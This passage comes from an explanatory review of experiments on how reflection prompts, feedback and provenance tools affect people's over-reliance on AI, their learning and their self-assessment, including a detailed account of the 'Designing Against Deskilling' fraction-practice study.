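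Before the final judgement, one group of participants had to identify the assumptions behind a step in the plan. A second group had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a fourth got no questions.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered the "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one in over-reliance. According to the paper's summary, the assumption questions reduced over-reliance, but people who got them did not over-rely significantly less than people who got no questions.

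A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In it, the assumption questions came last for accuracy instead of first, with 55% lower odds of a right judgement than no questions. The order of the tasks was also reversed, with drafts containing planted errors appearing easier to judge than sound ones. The statistical model may have predicted wrong judgements instead of right ones, in which case the analysis favours the assumption questions over no questions. Otherwise, it counts against them.

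Singh (2025), in *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, studied 40 university students using an AI search tool. Prompts to pause, assess their understanding and consider other perspectives led students to explore more topics and ask deeper follow-up questions. These results show greater engagement but not whether students judged themselves more accurately, since a student could explore more topics and still overestimate how much she had learned.

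The Deep3 study comes closer to measuring self-knowledge. It provides weak evidence that explaining a chatbot's answers back makes students' ratings of their own understanding match their grades more closely.

### Feedback on how much people hand over

*Designing Against Deskilling* tested a remedy that describes the user's own behaviour without changing the AI's answers. In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised fraction arithmetic on ten problems and then took a six-question test without AI. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem.

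The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One group practised without AI. The other four had a chat assistant that explained how to approach a problem but gave the full answer only if asked. One of these four had only the assistant.

Another group got feedback after each practice problem. A language model read the person's chat and wrote a short note covering how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and something to notice on the next problem. A bar showed who had done the work on the problem, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The note did not tell people how much help to ask for.

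Another group earned 10 points for a right answer if they had asked for no help or only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for a partial result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value. The last group got both the feedback and the points.

The table gives the main results. The second column shows the share of practice problems, excluding the first, on which people asked for the full answer. Bias is measured as a number of questions, out of six.

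| Group | Full answers requested | Unaided test score | Bias | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% | −0.93 | 0.75 |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% | −0.53 | 0.70 |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% | −0.60 | 0.75 |
| Assistant and reward | 15% | 58% | −0.68 | 0.76 |
| Assistant, feedback and reward | 10% | 64% | −0.55 | 0.72 |

The researchers compared the two groups that got feedback with the two that had the assistant but no feedback. Feedback lowered the share of full answers requested by 5 percentage points (95% interval 1 to 9) and raised test scores by 5 points (−0.1 to 10.7). In their main analysis, feedback halved the odds of requesting a full answer and raised the odds of getting a test question right by 51%.

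The evidence that feedback improved test scores is borderline. The researchers used a one-sided test because they had predicted an improvement, and it gave p = 0.030, but a two-sided test would have given about 0.06. People with feedback also did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so the feedback may have prevented a small loss of learning rather than produced a gain.

Feedback mainly reduced how often people asked for one full answer after another. About the same share of people requested at least one full answer with feedback alone (38%) as with the assistant alone (39%). But after requesting one, people with feedback requested the next one too in 56% of cases, compared with 70% for people without feedback.

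The fall in requests for full answers probably doesn't explain the whole improvement in scores. Participants who requested full answers 10 percentage points more often had 32% lower odds of getting a test question right. Even if requesting answers caused all of that difference, a fall of 5 percentage points would account for only about half the estimated effect of feedback. The rest may be chance, or the notes may have made people practise more carefully.

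The reward led people to use the assistant less, but it did not significantly reduce requests for full answers or improve test scores. People may have avoided useful hints along with the answers, even though hints carried no penalty. Paying people for accurate self-estimates had also failed to help in the law-school experiments.

### Why behaviour changed without better self-assessment

People in all five groups underestimated their test scores, and neither bias nor sensitivity differed significantly between groups. The reported figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to +0.3 questions for the difference in bias between the feedback group and the group that had only the assistant, so a large effect is unlikely. Individual errors were no less spread out with feedback, so individual predictions do not seem to have improved either.

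The result for sensitivity is less informative. The researchers could not calculate AUC for 303 of the 704 people, who got every question right or every question wrong. For the rest, AUC was based on just six questions each.

In Nelson and Narens's terms, the feedback improved control without measurably improving monitoring. This is possible because the software did some of the monitoring. A person who reads that the assistant did most of the last problem can decide to do more of the next one without getting any better at noticing how much the assistant does. She might therefore go back to doing less when the feedback stops. The experiment can't show whether this would happen, because the test came right after practice.

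The notes also contained little that could have improved participants' predictions. The researchers instructed the language model never to mention whether a person's work was right or how they might do on a later test. Participants could check their work against the solutions, but every group saw those. A reminder of how much they had relied on the assistant could even have made their predictions worse, because they already underestimated themselves.

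The notes are most directly relevant to how people judge their own share of the practice, which nobody measured. The researchers could have asked people to estimate that share and compared the answers with the chat logs. Feedback might have made those estimates more accurate without changing predictions of the test score.

People may also have changed their behaviour because a note about each use of the assistant reminded them that someone was recording it. Some may have asked for fewer answers to look better, which would still have given them more practice.

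### Results, unaided tests and records

Feedback on right and wrong answers should help people assess themselves more directly, but its effects have varied. It improved people's calibration in a preliminary experiment by Ma and colleagues, but in Fügener and colleagues' work it did not help people choose which photographs to hand to the AI.

The most direct way for the employee to learn what she can do alone is to take an unaided test. If she predicts her score first, she also learns how far off her prediction was. A short test gives only a rough estimate, though. If she would get 60% of tenancy questions right in the long run, her score on ten of them will often be anywhere from 4 to 8. With 50 questions, it will usually be within 14 percentage points of her true level. She could reach 50 by answering a few questions alone each week.

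To judge how much of a finished report is her own work, a writer needs a record of how it was written, because a test taken without AI can't show her share. Provenance tools such as HaLLMark and DraftMarks keep or display traces of how a person and an AI produced a text together, so she doesn't have to rely on memory.

Such tools would help most if they recorded the source of ideas as well as of wording, because people in the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues were worse at remembering where ideas came from than who had written the sentences. If the employee reads a suggestion in the chat and types it into the report in her own words, a tool that only highlights the chatbot's sentences would show the idea as hers.

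A complete record, even one analysed by CoTrace, doesn't show how much credit each contribution deserves, because any percentage depends on how credit is defined. Researchers testing a provenance tool should therefore ask writers to name the source of particular ideas, with and without access to the record, since those answers can be right or wrong.

### Does reflection add to the load?

Using AI already demands a lot of self-monitoring, so a prompt to reflect could add to the burden it is meant to relieve. People might also dislike or skip such prompts.

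The experiments found little sign of a large increase in effort. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in overall workload between people who answered questions about the AI's plan and those who did not. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people with feedback rated the effort of practice at 7.2 out of 9, compared with 7.6 for those who had only the assistant, a difference that could be due to chance. Eleftheriou and colleagues found no significant difference in workload between the four versions of Deep3.

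These results do not prove that reflection takes no extra effort. The sessions were short, and a question that seems interesting at first may become tiresome after hundreds of tasks. Equal workload can also mean that people did not reflect much. Reflection can also take more time. In Bo and colleagues' counting task, people whose advice left out the final answer spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people who got plain advice.

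Skipping is a problem when quizzes are optional. The version of Deep3 that raised counterarguments offered students about 2.5 quizzes per task, and they answered about 0.8. They may have skipped quizzes they didn't need or, equally, ones that would have exposed a gap.

The evidence on whether users dislike forcing steps and questions is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the system as more complex when it included forcing steps, but did not rate the task as more difficult. People who enjoy demanding thought liked the forcing steps less than immediate suggestions, while others showed no clear preference. In interviews by Ghosh and colleagues, one participant complained that a "what if" question "interrupted my thought process", but 7 of the 12 people interviewed named the version without questions as the least useful.

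People's opinions are also an unreliable guide to what works. In the larger experiment, participants rated the combination of the two kinds of question as more helpful than either kind alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

Tankelevitch and colleagues expect that better metacognition will eventually save more effort than prompts to reflect require. This is still a hypothesis, but they cite a study in which students benefited most when such prompts gradually faded out. Fading out the prompts can also show whether people have learned to reflect on their own or only do so when reminded.

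A tool could also prompt users only when a prompt is likely to matter. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 5 are wrong. Prompting the user after every answer interrupts her unnecessarily 95 times. If the tool prompts her only on the 20 answers with the lowest model confidence, and those include 4 of the 5 errors, it interrupts her unnecessarily 16 times and misses one error. This works only if the model's low confidence predicts its mistakes well.

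### Asking less of the user

Designers can lower the demands AI places on people instead of training people to meet them. Tankelevitch and colleagues propose doing this through explanations and customisation. An explanation could show which part of a prompt led to which part of a draft, so that a user who gets a stiff email can tell whether her instructions caused it. Customisation could let her set the length or tone once instead of describing it every time.

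AI explanations made estate agents less overconfident in von Zahn and colleagues' experiment, but showing people an AI's reasoning did not improve their estimates of their own law-school scores. An explanation also gives people more to read and judge, so it reduces the demand on them only if it answers a question they would otherwise have had to work out.

Customisation can also add demands, because users have to know which settings matter and whether changing them helped. In a study of programmers by Perry and colleagues, which Tankelevitch and colleagues discuss, half the participants never changed any of the AI's settings, although many of them produced insecure code. A few well-chosen options may help beginners more than full control, which suits people who already know what they want to change.

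### What the user, the interface and the model can each do

Users can answer a question themselves before asking the AI, note where an idea came from, or test themselves, all without any change to the tool. But they have to notice that they need these habits. Someone who believes she understands the rent index has little reason to test herself on it.

An interface can automate the same steps by keeping a record, delaying an answer, or showing someone that she has asked for six full answers in a row. But it can record only what happens inside it. If the employee thinks through a problem on the bus and then types a short request, the record will make her contribution look smaller than it was.

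A model can reduce how much checking and self-restraint users need by expressing doubt when it is likely to be wrong, avoiding flattery, and offering guidance before a full solution. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people with only the assistant did not score significantly lower on the unaided test than people without AI. The researchers suggest this was because the assistant gave full answers only on request, and fewer than 40% of people in that group ever asked for one. That explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not compare this assistant with one that gave answers immediately, and the results do not rule out some harm.

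They also propose that an ordinary assistant mention a pattern after it has helped, for example that it has solved five similar problems this week and that the user has not practised the difficult step. This would not withhold any help, but it would be useful only to someone who wants to learn. The employee needs the answer when a tenant is waiting for a reply, but she may prefer a hint when she is preparing for the training day. She will probably have to tell the chatbot which she wants.
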